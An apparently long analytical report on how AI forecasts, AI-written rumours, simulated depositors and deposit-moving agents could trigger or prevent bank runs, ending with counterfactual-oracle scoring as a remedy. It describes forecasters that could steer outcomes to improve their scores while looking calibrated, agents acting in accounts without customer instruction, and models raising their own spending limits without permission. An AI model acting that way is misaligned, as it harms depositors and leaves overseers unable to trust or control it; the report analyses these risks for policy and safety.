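The mathematical case for drift is strong. It assumes only that readers react strongly and that the developer retrains on what happened. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining and gradient descent lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, and that which one they reach depends on accidents such as the starting point. Laboratory evidence shows that people can react strongly enough. Four of Arifovic and Jiang's groups followed random forecasts throughout, so retraining a system on their results would have largely confirmed both warnings and reassurances.

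There is less reason to expect drift in practice. Bank failures are rare, each bank can fail only once, and most banks start far from the tipping point, so retraining on real failures would be slow. A system that reasons about its readers could go through the same steps much faster. If it began with 55%, worked out that this would frighten depositors, and kept revising the forecast until it stopped changing, it could arrive at 98% before publishing anything.

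Changing a forecast can affect its expected score both by moving it closer to or further from a given outcome and by making that outcome more or less likely. Retraining ignores the second effect, so it doesn't reward steering the outcome. Neither does training a language model on existing text or on past questions with known answers. A developer would reward steering by publishing the forecasts, waiting to see what happens and reinforcing whatever scored well. Training would then favour forecasts that make outcomes predictable, even if the system had no plan and no concept of a bank run.

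The evidence for steering is that, in theory, it can improve a forecaster's score. Oesterheld and colleagues assume a forecaster that knows how people will react and picks the best-scoring forecast, but they do not report a real system that behaves this way. A forecaster with little influence also has little to gain from steering. But where a bank has two stable fixed points, a very small difference in score could determine which one the forecaster picks, and that choice would matter greatly to depositors.

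Outcomes alone would not reveal either problem. Perdomo observes that a well-calibrated forecaster can shape events while its record looks like that of an excellent observer with no influence. If a system gives many banks a 98% chance of failure and 98% of them fail, an auditor who compares forecasts with outcomes will find nothing wrong. To detect the forecasts' influence, she would have to know what would have happened to the same banks without them, which is what counterfactual forecasts try to predict.

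## AI-written rumours and simulated depositors, 2025–2026

The effect of an AI-written rumour, like that of a forecast, is the difference between what people do after seeing it and what they would have done otherwise. Press coverage of the best-known study of such rumours describes only people who saw them. Two other research projects have used language models to simulate depositors. Researchers can test these simulated depositors with the same scare many times under different conditions, but the results apply to real depositors only if the models behave enough like people.

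### How far £10 of advertising goes

In February 2025 the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a study of AI-written rumours about British banks. They used generative AI to produce false headlines, imitation news sites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was not safe, and showed these to 500 people in the UK. Tech Monitor reports that 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely. About 80% said they were likely to share the material, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025). The researchers estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits, according to Reuters' *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025).

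The study projects that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw. Among 1,000 people like those in the sample, 336 would be extremely likely to move their money and 272 somewhat likely. The researchers seem to have assumed that 80 per cent of the first group and half of the second would withdraw, since that gives 405.

| Step | Result for 1,000 viewers | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
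| Say they are likely to move money | 608 people | Survey answers |
| Move it | 405 people | Apparently an assumption |
| Each moves the average balance of £8,267 | £3.3 million | A real average, and an assumption that people move all of it |
| Viewers share the material | £10.7 million | Survey answers on sharing, and an assumption about how others react |
| Cost of moving £1 million | £10 | Advert prices, and an estimate of how many people see the adverts |

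The survey answers are the only measurements of how anyone reacted, and they are hard to interpret because none of these reports mentions a comparison group. Some of the 60.8% may have been planning to change banks anyway, and others may say yes to any worrying question about their savings. The reports also don't mention a comparison with rumours written by people, so the study is not evidence that AI makes a rumour more convincing. It does show that AI can produce rumours quickly, since the researchers found they could generate 1,000 tweets in under a minute.

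Survey respondents also read the material because a researcher asked them to, while most people scroll past adverts. Saying you are likely to withdraw also takes less effort than withdrawing. In the run on the small Indian bank in 2001, about 3% of depositors withdrew most of their money. If 3% of the 1,000 viewers did so, they would move about £250,000 instead of £3.3 million. This shows how much the result depends on the assumption that 405 viewers would withdraw, but it is not a better forecast, because the two situations differ in many ways. Most British savers also had little reason to act, because the average balance was about a tenth of the £85,000 that deposit insurance covered at the time.

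At the study's rate, £10,000 of adverts would move £1 billion of deposits, about what savers withdrew from Northern Rock on the first day of the run. If that were true, anyone betting against a bank's shares could bring the bank down for £10,000, and we would probably have seen several attempts.

The method could also underestimate the danger to a particular bank. It adds up people's separate reactions to the material, so it leaves out strategic complementarity. The withdrawal of £3.3 million would go unnoticed if the 405 people used many different banks, but if they all used one small bank and queued outside it, other customers would have a reason to join them.

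### Testing a bank's reply on synthetic customers

*Bank Run, Interrupted* (Kazinnik, 2024) studies what a bank or an official can say once a rumour is spreading. Kazinnik gave a language model a series of identities, asked each one whether it would withdraw, and compared the pattern of answers with earlier research on real depositors. She later checked the results directly against a March 2025 survey of 1,200 Americans.

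In the experiment described in the online appendix to *Bank Run, Interrupted*, every participant reads that a local bank, not their own, is having a run, and that a popular social media user is urging people to take their money out of American banks. They also learn that some of their deposits are uninsured. Each participant then sees one of eight follow-ups, chosen at random, and answers yes or no to whether they would withdraw their money.

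| Follow-up | What it contains |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only the alarming post |
| Friend | A friend has withdrawn money from your bank |
| Bank email | A formal message saying the bank is strong, and citing its audits |
| Bank text | A short, informal message from your contact at the bank |
| President | A headline saying he affirms that banks are stable |
| Federal Reserve chair | A headline saying he confirms that the system is strong |
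| Regional Reserve Bank | A post about the damage that runs did in the Great Depression |
| Placebo | A headline about mild November weather |

The weather headline is there because people may calm down after reading anything else, and a reassurance has to do better than that.

The synthetic customers came from Gemma, a family of language models that Google lets anyone download. Kazinnik varied their age, sex, income and education, with equal numbers in each category. She used the human answers to correct the model's errors, then had it react to many more versions of the messages that varied in tone, strength and content. The published version of *Bank Run, Interrupted* concludes that direct, personal messages from the bank "substantially reduce withdrawal intent" if they reassure strongly and explicitly say that the bank will survive.

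Part of that conclusion is based only on the model, because the people in the survey saw just two messages from a bank, and neither included a statement that the bank would survive. With about 150 people per follow-up, the survey also can't reliably distinguish two messages unless their effects differ by at least about 11 percentage points. A quarter of the synthetic customers had not finished high school, compared with about 1% of the people surveyed, or around a dozen people. They were spread over eight follow-ups, which is far too few to check how this group reacts.

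A larger survey suggests that official reassurance can work too. ABA Banking Journal reports that researchers polled about 6,000 American households after Silicon Valley Bank failed. News of the failure made people more likely to withdraw if they had not already heard about it, but information from the Federal Reserve and about federal deposit insurance greatly reduced this effect. According to an index entry for *Keep Calm and Bank On*, apparently the same study, messages from President Biden mainly reached his own voters. Facts about insurance remove people's reason to run, whereas a headline calling the system strong works only if they trust its source.

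These surveys measure how a message affects one person at a time. A depositor who reads a private email can't tell from it whether others are convinced too, and no respondent could see a queue like the one in Toyokawa, where customers misread the bank's own notice.

### From one answer to a run

Kazinnik uses a contagion model to estimate the combined effect of individual answers. It has 600 depositors, each linked to about eight others. Most links are local, but the model redirects one in ten at random so that news can reach distant parts of the network. Depositors start paying attention at different times. They then combine their own information, a public signal about the bank's survival, and the share of their contacts who have withdrawn. Each depositor withdraws when her worry exceeds her threshold, which is 56% on average.

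When contacts' influence is at full strength, the model adds the share of a depositor's contacts who have withdrawn to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of her belief each round. If she starts at 50% and half her contacts have withdrawn, this alone raises her belief to 62%, above the average threshold. After two more rounds it reaches 82%, even if no more of her contacts withdraw. Contacts who stay never lower her belief, so only the other signals can.

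The survey and the synthetic answers determine how each message changes people's willingness to withdraw. Kazinnik set the strength of contacts' influence, the thresholds and the shape of the network in advance. The model is useful for ranking messages because these settings are the same for every message. Its estimate of how large a run would become depends on these contagion settings, which nobody has measured.

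### A simulated Silicon Valley Bank

In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) use a language model to make depositors' decisions during a run. They simulate three banks with 50 depositors each. One is modelled on SVB, one on First Republic, which failed seven weeks after SVB, and one on a safer regional bank. Each depositor is a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The simulation has 50 rounds, each representing about four hours. In each round, every depositor chooses whether to withdraw or stay and can write a post for other depositors to read.

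The prompt gives the depositor's insurance status, balance, risk tolerance, and trust in social media and in the bank's finances. It also gives the bank's cash, long-term assets, deposits and probability of default, the share of depositors who withdrew in the last round, and recent posts from the depositor's contacts. Rajan and Ruaño based the network of contacts on Twitter activity around SVB, where a few accounts produced most of what was retweeted.

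The prompt also encourages a run. It tells the model that it is simulating a depositor "during a possible bank run", and that the depositor is more likely to withdraw if the probability of default is high, many contacts are worried, or many people withdrew in the last round. Simulated depositors who follow one another are therefore partly following instructions. The prompt also warns uninsured depositors that they will probably lose most or all of their money if the bank fails, but Rajan and Ruaño themselves calculate that SVB could have paid about 93 cents on the dollar even if everybody had run.

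The simulation then reinforces these instructions. The bank's probability of default rises whenever more than about 6% of depositors withdraw in a round, and the next prompt includes the updated probability.

In the main simulation, SVB loses 30% of its deposits and fails, First Republic loses 40% and fails, and the regional bank loses 6% and survives. This matches the order of events in 2023, but Rajan and Ruaño wrote much of that order into the model. SVB's probability of default rises according to a script. A bank can pay out at most 10% of its initial deposits per round, and it closes once withdrawals pass 25% at SVB or 35% at First Republic. Paying out the maximum each round would give exactly 30% and 40%, so the totals may reflect these rules more than the depositors' decisions. The totals also come from a single run.

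Rajan and Ruaño also ran 4,900 simulations, 20 for each combination of settings. They switched the links between banks on and off to find out what makes First Republic fail.

| What was switched on | First Republic failed in |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 of 20 runs |
| Spillover of news about SVB | 1 of 20 |
| Contacts within each bank | 1 of 20 |
| Depositors who connect the two banks | 4 of 20 |
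| Contacts and connecting depositors | 13 of 20 |
| All three | 17 of 20 |

Contacts and connecting depositors have a much larger effect together than separately, because a customer of both banks brings the scare to First Republic and the contacts there spread it. This is useful to regulators, who usually look for links between banks' assets rather than their customers. Rajan and Ruaño's claim of a sharp tipping point is weaker. They say First Republic usually survives when the news spillover is below about 0.10, but it failed in 13 of 20 runs with no spillover, and the difference between 13 and 17 could easily be chance.

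They also report that replacing the language model with a simple formula gives the same overall pattern, which they take as a sign that the result is robust. The match also means the pattern comes mainly from the network and the bank's rules, so it is weak evidence of how language models or people behave.

Their comparison with global games contains an error. They put the bank's strength at 0.93 and say depositors withdraw if their signal is below about 0.25. With the small signal errors they assume, almost nobody would withdraw, but they report that the theory predicts more than 99% of depositors would. The simulation therefore doesn't outperform the theory in the way their table suggests.

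### Where simulated depositors differ from people

Rajan and Ruaño tested their model against people, using a laboratory experiment in which participants chose between a risky and a safer bank and then decided whether to withdraw. Like the participants, the model chose the safer bank more often as the risk grew, and withdrew early mainly when the risk was high. The prompt for this test described the payoffs but did not tell the model when to be more likely to withdraw. The simulated depositors got a different prompt, so the test supports gpt-4.1-mini's handling of the game more than the realism of the simulation.

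In the simulation, 81.3% of uninsured depositors and 34.5% of insured ones withdrew. These figures must include requests that the banks did not pay, since no bank lost more than 40% of its deposits. *A Tale of Two Runs* also finds that real uninsured depositors are "far more likely" to run than insured ones. But at the small Indian bank, 35% of uninsured depositors and 2.5% of insured ones ran, a ratio of 14 to 1, compared with 2.4 to 1 in the simulation. The simulated insured depositors seem far too likely to withdraw, perhaps because the prompt told them to respond to other people's worry.

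A synthetic customer defined by age, sex, income and education also has no history with her bank and no friend who works there. Borrowers were less likely to run at the bank Iyer and Puri studied, but *A Tale of Two Runs* found that borrowers and bank staff were more likely to run when a bank was in real trouble, probably because they knew more about it.

Language models also vary less than people. Rajan and Ruaño found that gpt-4.1-mini's choices were more uniform than the laboratory participants'. The explanations in Kazinnik's appendix give a similar impression. Three of the eight printed examples of Gemma's reasons for withdrawing include the words "That tweet scared me". The people's reasons are more varied. One person who withdrew made Merton's argument, observing that "rumors become reality when enough people panic".

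This lack of variety can change whether a run happens. Suppose a rumour frightens 10 of a bank's 100 depositors into leaving, and each of the other 90 leaves once the number of withdrawals reaches a personal threshold. If all 90 have a threshold of 30, nobody follows the first 10. If their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 60, the average is still 30, but the 10 withdrawals become about 25, then 48, then 81, and finally everyone leaves. A simulation can therefore get the average depositor right and still miss the run, and asking the same model for thousands more answers won't correct this.

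### Whether language models follow the crowd

The Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits* (2025) repeats classic experiments on herding among traders with language models in place of people. The models relied mostly on their own information and copied other traders less than people had. They did copy others when the researchers told them to maximise profit and copying was the profitable choice.

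This is only partly reassuring about bank runs. A trader copies others because they may know something about the asset, but a depositor may have reason to follow a crowd she is certain knows nothing, since its withdrawals could make the bank fail. A model that ignores other people's opinions might therefore still join a run.

*Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, uses a game closer to a run, in which investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025) explains that an investor can leave early with a smaller, certain payment or stay for a possibly larger one. The value of staying depends partly on how many others leave. The researchers compared language models with Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error which action brings the highest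 reward.

The Q-learning programs coordinated well, but when the fund could default they withdrew far too often. This is probably because a program that has lost money by staying rarely stays again, so it doesn't learn when staying has become safe. According to the team's summary for the European Central Bank, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict.

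Language models herd less than people in one setting and run less than simpler programs in another, yet they run readily in Rajan and Ruaño's simulation. The prompts probably explain much of this difference. The Federal Reserve experiments show that changing the instructions alone can make a model follow others instead of relying on its own information. A model's behaviour under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how people behave, or of how a model would behave under another prompt if it managed real deposits.

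These models are most useful for choosing what to test on people. A bank could have a model compare hundreds of draft replies to a rumour in an afternoon, then try the best few on a proper sample of customers. Kazinnik's study comes close to this, although the human survey came first.

### Looking for a real case

There does not seem to be a documented case of AI-made content starting a real wave of withdrawals. *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns*, a February 2025 entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classed the danger as a "hazard" because no run had occurred. The trade publication PYMNTS, in *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack*, also treats such a run as a possibility, and notes that neither AI nor fraud caused SVB's collapse. Revolut's head of financial crime told Reuters that such an event was unlikely but possible.

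The UK study cited First Republic as an example of how bot networks can speed up a bank's failure, according to Tech Monitor. But about 68% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, higher interest rates had reduced the value of its loans, and its customers had just seen SVB fail. Those reasons would be enough for a run without bots. Bots can also spread posts written by people rather than AI.

No such case is known, but one would be hard to recognise. An investigator would have to show that an AI system produced the rumour, that the people who withdrew had seen it, and that they would otherwise have stayed. Software for detecting AI-written text makes mistakes, and the evidence gets weaker when people retype a message or pass on a screenshot. Banks record who withdrew and social networks record who saw a post, but neither normally has both records. Much of the conversation also takes place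 in private chats. Police in Toyokawa traced a rumour to three schoolgirls because people in the small town remembered who had told them.

Such campaigns have also become more common, which makes it harder to pick out one that mattered. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reports that AI has helped political influence campaigns produce more material, faster. Lawfare describes such operations against banks as "cheap, fast, and borderless", so the people behind one may be beyond the reach of police in the bank's country. Lawfare also notes that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide, did not examine social media in its first review of the 2023 bank failures.

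Paid adverts would be the easiest to investigate, because the platform records who saw them. If the bank and the platform shared their data, an investigator could compare withdrawals by customers who saw an advert with those by similar customers who did not. The UK researchers recommend that banks link their monitoring of social media and withdrawals, which would help establish the timing but not which customers had seen the rumour.

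A run that began with chatbot answers would be even harder to recognise. If several thousand customers each asked a chatbot whether their bank was safe and got the same wrong answer, there would be no viral post to find. The bank would see only the withdrawals, and the evidence of what caused them would be in the AI company's logs.

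## Software that spreads, reads and acts on statements: United Airlines 2008 to deposit-moving agents

In 2008, software helped to spread a six-year-old article about United Airlines' bankruptcy. On 8 September, traders mistook it for fresh news, and the shares lost three quarters of their value in about three minutes. Researchers could follow the effects minute by minute, whereas a run that began with private chatbot answers would be hard to trace.

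The *Chicago Tribune* had published the article in December 2002, when United's parent company filed for bankruptcy. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) describes how it resurfaced. On Sunday 7 September, the article apparently got into the list of most viewed business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper. A Google program that scans news sites found it and added it to Google's search results. The next morning, an employee of a financial research firm found it and sent a summary to Bloomberg's service for finance professionals. The employee had searched for "united bankruptcy 2008", according to Techdirt's *United Airlines Shares Plummet 75% On Misinformation; Blame Game Begins* (2008).

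| Time | What happened | Share price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous close | | $12.30 |
| 10:53 | The summary reaches Bloomberg's service | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The shares start to fall sharply | |
| 11:00 | Lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline appears on Bloomberg News terminals | |
| 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | Halted |
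| 11:29 | Bloomberg says the story dates from 2002 | Halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

As in Toyokawa, nobody in this chain seems to have lied. Schaper reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the research firm insisted the story had carried the date 8 September 2008, while a Tribune spokesman replied that its content was clearly about 2002. The article mentioned a United share price of 97 cents, so a reader who compared that with the current price of $12 would have noticed the mistake. But a trader who stopped to check would have sold later than one who didn't, and at a much lower price if the news had been true.

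The shares had recovered to about $8 before anyone published a denial, so some buyers must have doubted the story or thought the price too low. Carvalho and colleagues estimated what the price would have been without the story, using the overall stock market, other airline shares and the price of oil. United's shares were still unusually low after three trading days and reached the estimated price only on the seventh. The shares of four other large American airlines also fell by 26% to 32% at their lowest that morning and took days to recover fully. Carvalho and colleagues considered possible explanations, including the trouble at American banks in the week before Lehman Brothers failed, but found no evidence for any of them.

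### Why a share recovers and a drained bank may not

At $3, anyone who knew the story was old could buy shares worth about $12. Each frightened seller lowered the price further, which gave informed buyers a stronger reason to buy. This is the opposite of strategic complementarity, and it limits how long a false story can depress a price. United lost no cash, because investors were trading the shares with each other.

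A deposit has no market price that can fall until buyers step in. The bank pays out £1 for every £1 withdrawn and may have to sell assets cheaply to do so. Suppose 40 of the 100 depositors at the small bank withdraw because of a false report. An hour later, all 40 learn the truth and return their money. The bank now has £40 in cash and assets that will be worth £51.43 in a year, when it will owe £110. If the false report was that the bank was insolvent, it is now true, even though nobody believes it any more. The bank could have recovered fully only if 14 or fewer people had withdrawn, or if the buyers had sold the assets back at the low price they paid.

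A central bank can prevent this by lending against the assets, so the bank does not have to sell them. When depositors return, the bank repays the loan, and the run has cost it little more than the interest.

A mistake like the one in 2008 would be more dangerous if it were about a bank. The share price could recover by the afternoon, but by then depositors might have seen the fall and withdrawn money the bank could not spare.

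### Agents in customer accounts

In 2008, software found and distributed the story, but a person chose to pass it on. An AI agent with access to a bank account can read a story, judge it and move the money with no human involvement.

Such agents have already reached American banks. In *Scoop*, published by the news site Axios on 22 October, Mills (2026) reported that major banks were finding third-party agents in customers' accounts without the banks' authorisation. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks forbid. Some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act without the customer's instructions, according to Mills's unnamed sources. Many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson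 said the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

On 16 November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr told a conference in Milan that agents might also speed up bank runs (Barr, 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*). Customers once had to make transfers themselves, he said, but agents could detect differences in interest rates or signs about a bank's stability and move money at once, "potentially accelerating runs that unfold in minutes". *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) points out that the warning covers legitimate agents that do what their users want.

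Reuters also reports that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Fed's latest Financial Stability Report named AI as a risk to the financial system. They pointed to cyberattacks, complicated AI-related financing and disappointing AI profits, so the figure is of little use for judging the risk of bank runs.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, had raised a similar concern about markets in a speech on 30 June (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). If agents respond in the same way to the same triggers, "they could amplify volatility in stress", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Euronext reports that she cited a survey in which 52% of finance firms already used AI agents, but said trading firms mostly used them for lower-risk operational tasks.

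Barr and Breeden described what could happen, and neither cited a run that agents had caused. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reported in the trade newspaper American Banker that technical hurdles and depositor inertia make such runs unlikely. Inertia is a strong objection because many people leave savings in accounts that pay almost nothing, even though they could get a better rate with a few minutes' work. An agent changes this only for customers who have told it to manage their savings.

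The number of people who have let an AI agent move their money between banks is unknown. Crosman gives Meta's Muse as an example of an agent that might move deposits. A count of Muse's users would not provide that number, because people can use an agent without letting it move their money.

### Faster withdrawals

A bank can fail from quick withdrawals that it would have survived if they had been slower, because it gets better prices for its assets when it has time to find buyers. Suppose the small bank's assets would fetch £70 if sold within an hour and £90 if sold over a week. If 40 people leave over a week, the other 60 still get their £1.10 in full. If the same 40 leave within an hour, the other 60 get only £0.86 each and would have done better to leave too.

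All of this can happen with true statements, but false ones become more dangerous when people act on them faster, because there is less time to correct them. In Toyokawa, the rumour took five days to turn from a joke into a run. At United, the first denial appeared 23 minutes after the summary, by which time an agent that moved money within a minute would already have finished.

Customers with fast agents also give slower customers a reason to get one. If everyone runs on the small bank, the first 70 people get their money, so without agents each person has a 70% chance. If 50 of them have agents that always reach the front of the queue, all 50 get paid and the others compete for the remaining 20 places, with a 40% chance each. An agent is more useful to a customer once others have one. Officials' warnings that runs could take minutes also give anyone with uninsured money a reason to get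 an agent.

It is less clear how much agents would add, since banking apps have already removed most of the delay. SVB's customers ran within a day without agents. Regulators needed until Sunday to arrange a guarantee, so a ten-minute run on the Thursday would probably have ended the same way. Agents would matter more at a bank that could arrange a loan or sell shares within a day.

### Many customers with the same model

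If many customers' agents run on the same AI model, they may all make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose each of the 90 patient depositors at the small bank has an agent, and each agent has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the bank is about to fail. If the mistakes are independent, four or five agents withdraw on average, and the chance that enough withdraw to pass the tipping point of 28 is less than one in a million. If the agents all run on the same model and err together, there is a 5% chance that all 90 withdraw.

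A run can start even if the model serves only about a fifth of a bank's patient depositors. If 19 of the 90 agents share it, their withdrawals and those of the 10 people who need cash total 29, and the rest no longer gain by staying. One product could reach that share at a single bank even if few people used it elsewhere, because a bank's customers may choose similar products, as SVB's technology companies probably would have.

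Speaking about traders, Barr said that a few models trained on overlapping data could react alike, and that a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could then disrupt markets more widely, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags Market* (2026). He added that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. In April, the Bank of England told Parliament that it was simulating AI risks and that its tests would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

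At a sound bank, this part of the danger requires an error, either in what the agents read or in how they interpret it. The source could be a story like United's or a web page written to mislead agents. At a weak bank, the agents could all be right and still withdraw deposits at the same time. Agents with the same model do not always act alike, because they have different instructions and see different news. A shared flaw is also easier to fix than thousands of separate ones, if somebody finds it in time.

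### Leaving for a better rate

Agents that move savings to whichever bank pays most could drain a bank without a rumour or any fear of failure. Suppose a rival offers £1.12 in a year instead of the small bank's £1.10. Most customers ignore the 2p difference, but 19 have agents that act on it. Together with the 10 people who need cash, that makes 29 who leave, and those who stay can now expect only £0.99. Customers who ignored the 2p now have a reason to leave too, so ordinary competition has caused a run.

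The only statement involved is the rival's interest rate, which is true. Deposit insurance also works less well here, because it removes an insured saver's reason to fear a failure but not her wish for the extra 2p. It still prevents the second stage, since insured customers who ignored the better rate can safely keep ignoring it.

The small bank could stop the outflow by matching the rival's rate. If only the 10 people who need cash leave, it has enough to pay the other 90 about £1.14 each, so it could match a rival offering £1.12 but not one offering £1.15. The banks most at risk are therefore those whose assets earn too little to pay current rates, as SVB's bonds did in 2023. Such a bank depends on customers who accept less than they could get elsewhere, and its fundamentals get worse when those customers let an agent decide where to keep their money.

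Deposit-moving agents seem the most likely of the dangers discussed here, because customers gain from them in ordinary times and so have a reason to set them up in advance. Their use would also probably grow slowly enough for banks to notice. Banks could respond by holding more cash, making fewer long-term loans and paying savers more, which would make them safer but some loans more expensive.

### Agents that expect other agents

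An agent can also withdraw because it predicts that other agents will. In the global game, a forecast of 0.4 brought down a bank of strength 0.6, but only if depositors reasoned about one another for about eight rounds. Few people would reason that far, but a program could do so in a moment. The same reasoning can also save banks, because with an optimistic forecast of 0.6 it would lower the failure threshold from 0.50 to 0.23. However, people can reach the same result without reasoning in rounds, and in experiments by Heinemann and colleagues they came fairly close to the theory's prediction, so agents may differ from people less than the number of rounds suggests.

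This mechanism can start with a true statement, a false one or no news about the bank. A report that agents were moving deposits out of a bank might be enough to start it, even if the report was false when it appeared.

The outcome also depends on how agents expect one another to act. An agent that knows the others run on the same model can expect them to decide as it does. If they all stay they get £1.10 each, and if they all leave they get 70p on average, so it has a reason to stay. Critch and colleagues give a formal version of this for programs that can read each other's code. Two copies of a program that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate end up cooperating, while two copies of a program that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect end up defecting. For depositors, the safer instruction would be "leave unless you can prove that the others will stay". But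 real agents cannot read each other's code, and some of the other depositors are people.

Agents that learn from their own payoffs can make the problem worse. In the fund game that Anand and colleagues ran, programs using Q-learning withdrew far too often when the fund could default. The small bank shows how this can happen. Suppose a program estimates what staying pays, and after each result moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards that result. After many good years its estimate is £1.10. Then it stays through one run and gets nothing, which lowers the estimate to £0.99. Since leaving pays £1, the program now leaves every time. It gets no new results from staying, so its estimate remains at £0.99. But if runs happen one year in 20, staying pays about £1.05 on average, which is more than leaving pays.

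A program that occasionally tried leaving its money in the bank again would recover, but only if most of the others had not also learned from the run to withdraw. Most agents that ordinary customers could use today are language models, which were less prone to runs in that study. They could become more prone to runs if developers trained them by rewarding them for the money they made.

### Consent, limits and delays

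In his speech, Barr asked for strict authentication, explicit consent for specific actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. These measures would help banks tell whose instructions an agent is following, which they cannot do now, but the effect on runs is less certain.

Asking for consent involves the customer in the decision and would stop money from leaving while she sleeps, but she can approve a transfer with one tap. The request can also become a public signal. If thousands of customers receive "Your agent recommends moving your savings out of this bank" on the same morning, many will guess that others have received it too. Even a customer who had not thought about her bank for years would then have to decide whether to trust the bank. An agent that asks for consent should therefore at least explain whether the money is insured.

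Most banks have authorised read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills. An agent could then see a customer's balance but not move the money. This would stop agents from making withdrawals, but not customers who follow an agent's advice. A customer who wants an agent to act can also bypass the official connection by giving the agent her password, and the less that connection allows, the more tempting this becomes.

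Limiting how much agents can move each day would give a bank more time to find a loan. Suppose agents could move no more than a fifth of a customer's balance each day. Even if all 90 patient depositors at the small bank tried to leave, their agents would take out only £18 on the first day. Adding the £10 for people who need cash makes £28, which is about the tipping point. The bank would then have a night to find a loan before the next £18 left. The bank has to enforce the limit itself, because an agent may get round a limit that the agent controls. Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on wallets from the cryptocurrency company Circle without human permission.

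A delay on large transfers would help most against false reports. The exchange halted trading in United's shares for 83 minutes, and when trading resumed, the correction was public and the price had recovered most of its fall. A similar delay would give a bank time to answer a false story and to sell assets at better prices. It would help less against a true story, since depositors would still want to withdraw their money when the delay ended, but regulators could use the time to arrange support or an orderly closure.

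Limits and delays on withdrawals give depositors a reason to start withdrawing earlier, at a weaker sign of trouble, because they know they can't get all their money out at once. Dybvig made the same objection to letting banks suspend payments, and it applies more strongly to agents, which can watch for such signs all day. Delays also inconvenience people who need a large sum for other reasons, such as buying a house. A fixed delay that applies every day is probably safer than one that a bank introduces in a crisis, because depositors can't take it as a sign of trouble.

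Breeden went further for markets, saying that the Bank of England is considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Investors can usually wait an hour to sell a share, but stopping withdrawals from every bank would leave people unable to buy food or pay wages, as Roosevelt's closure of the banks did in 1933. A kill switch for deposits would therefore have to stop agents' transfers without stopping ordinary payments. A bank cannot do this yet if it cannot tell an agent from its owner.

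All these measures apply mainly to ordinary customers, but a few large depositors caused the runs of March 2023. If a company's finance department gave an agent control of its cash, that agent would have more money to move than an ordinary customer's agent and a better reason to move it, and a rule for retail accounts would not cover it. Lending against assets that the central bank has valued in advance would help no matter who was withdrawing, and it is the only safeguard here that could work as fast as the agents.

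## Designing forecasts and chatbot answers that do not start runs

Limits on AI agents slow the withdrawals that follow a frightening statement. Forecasters and AI developers can also change the statement, who can read it, or how they train the system that produces it.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

A forecaster gains nothing by steering events if it is scored only on forecasts that nobody read. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) turns this idea into a training method. Each time the system makes a forecast, a random draw decides whether anyone will see it. Usually people see it, and the system gets no reward. Occasionally nobody sees it, and an automatic process scores it against the outcome. Under a proper scoring rule, the system then does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such a system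 a counterfactual oracle.

They trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the right hidden forecast is 6. Publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8, and the only published forecast that would come true is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

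The S-shaped curve from the discussion of performative prediction gives a bank's chance of failure after a forecast is published. Suppose a bank has a 5% risk of failing if nobody reads a forecast. Publishing 5% lowers the risk to 3%. At another bank, a rumour has already raised that risk to 60%, and publishing 60% raises it to 69%. The system gains nothing from either change. It also never trains on the 69%, so it avoids the loop in which retraining moved a forecast from 55% to 98%. But publication still makes the second bank nine percentage points more likely to fail. On this curve, a published forecast of 2% would also have been correct, because the risk after publication would have been 2%.

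The same forecast can help if its reader can prevent the failure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. A central bank that reads a 60% chance of failure can lend to the bank and save it. Ordinary scoring would count that warning as a mistake, but counterfactual scoring would leave it out. Counterfactual scoring therefore suits forecasts for supervisors better than those for depositors.

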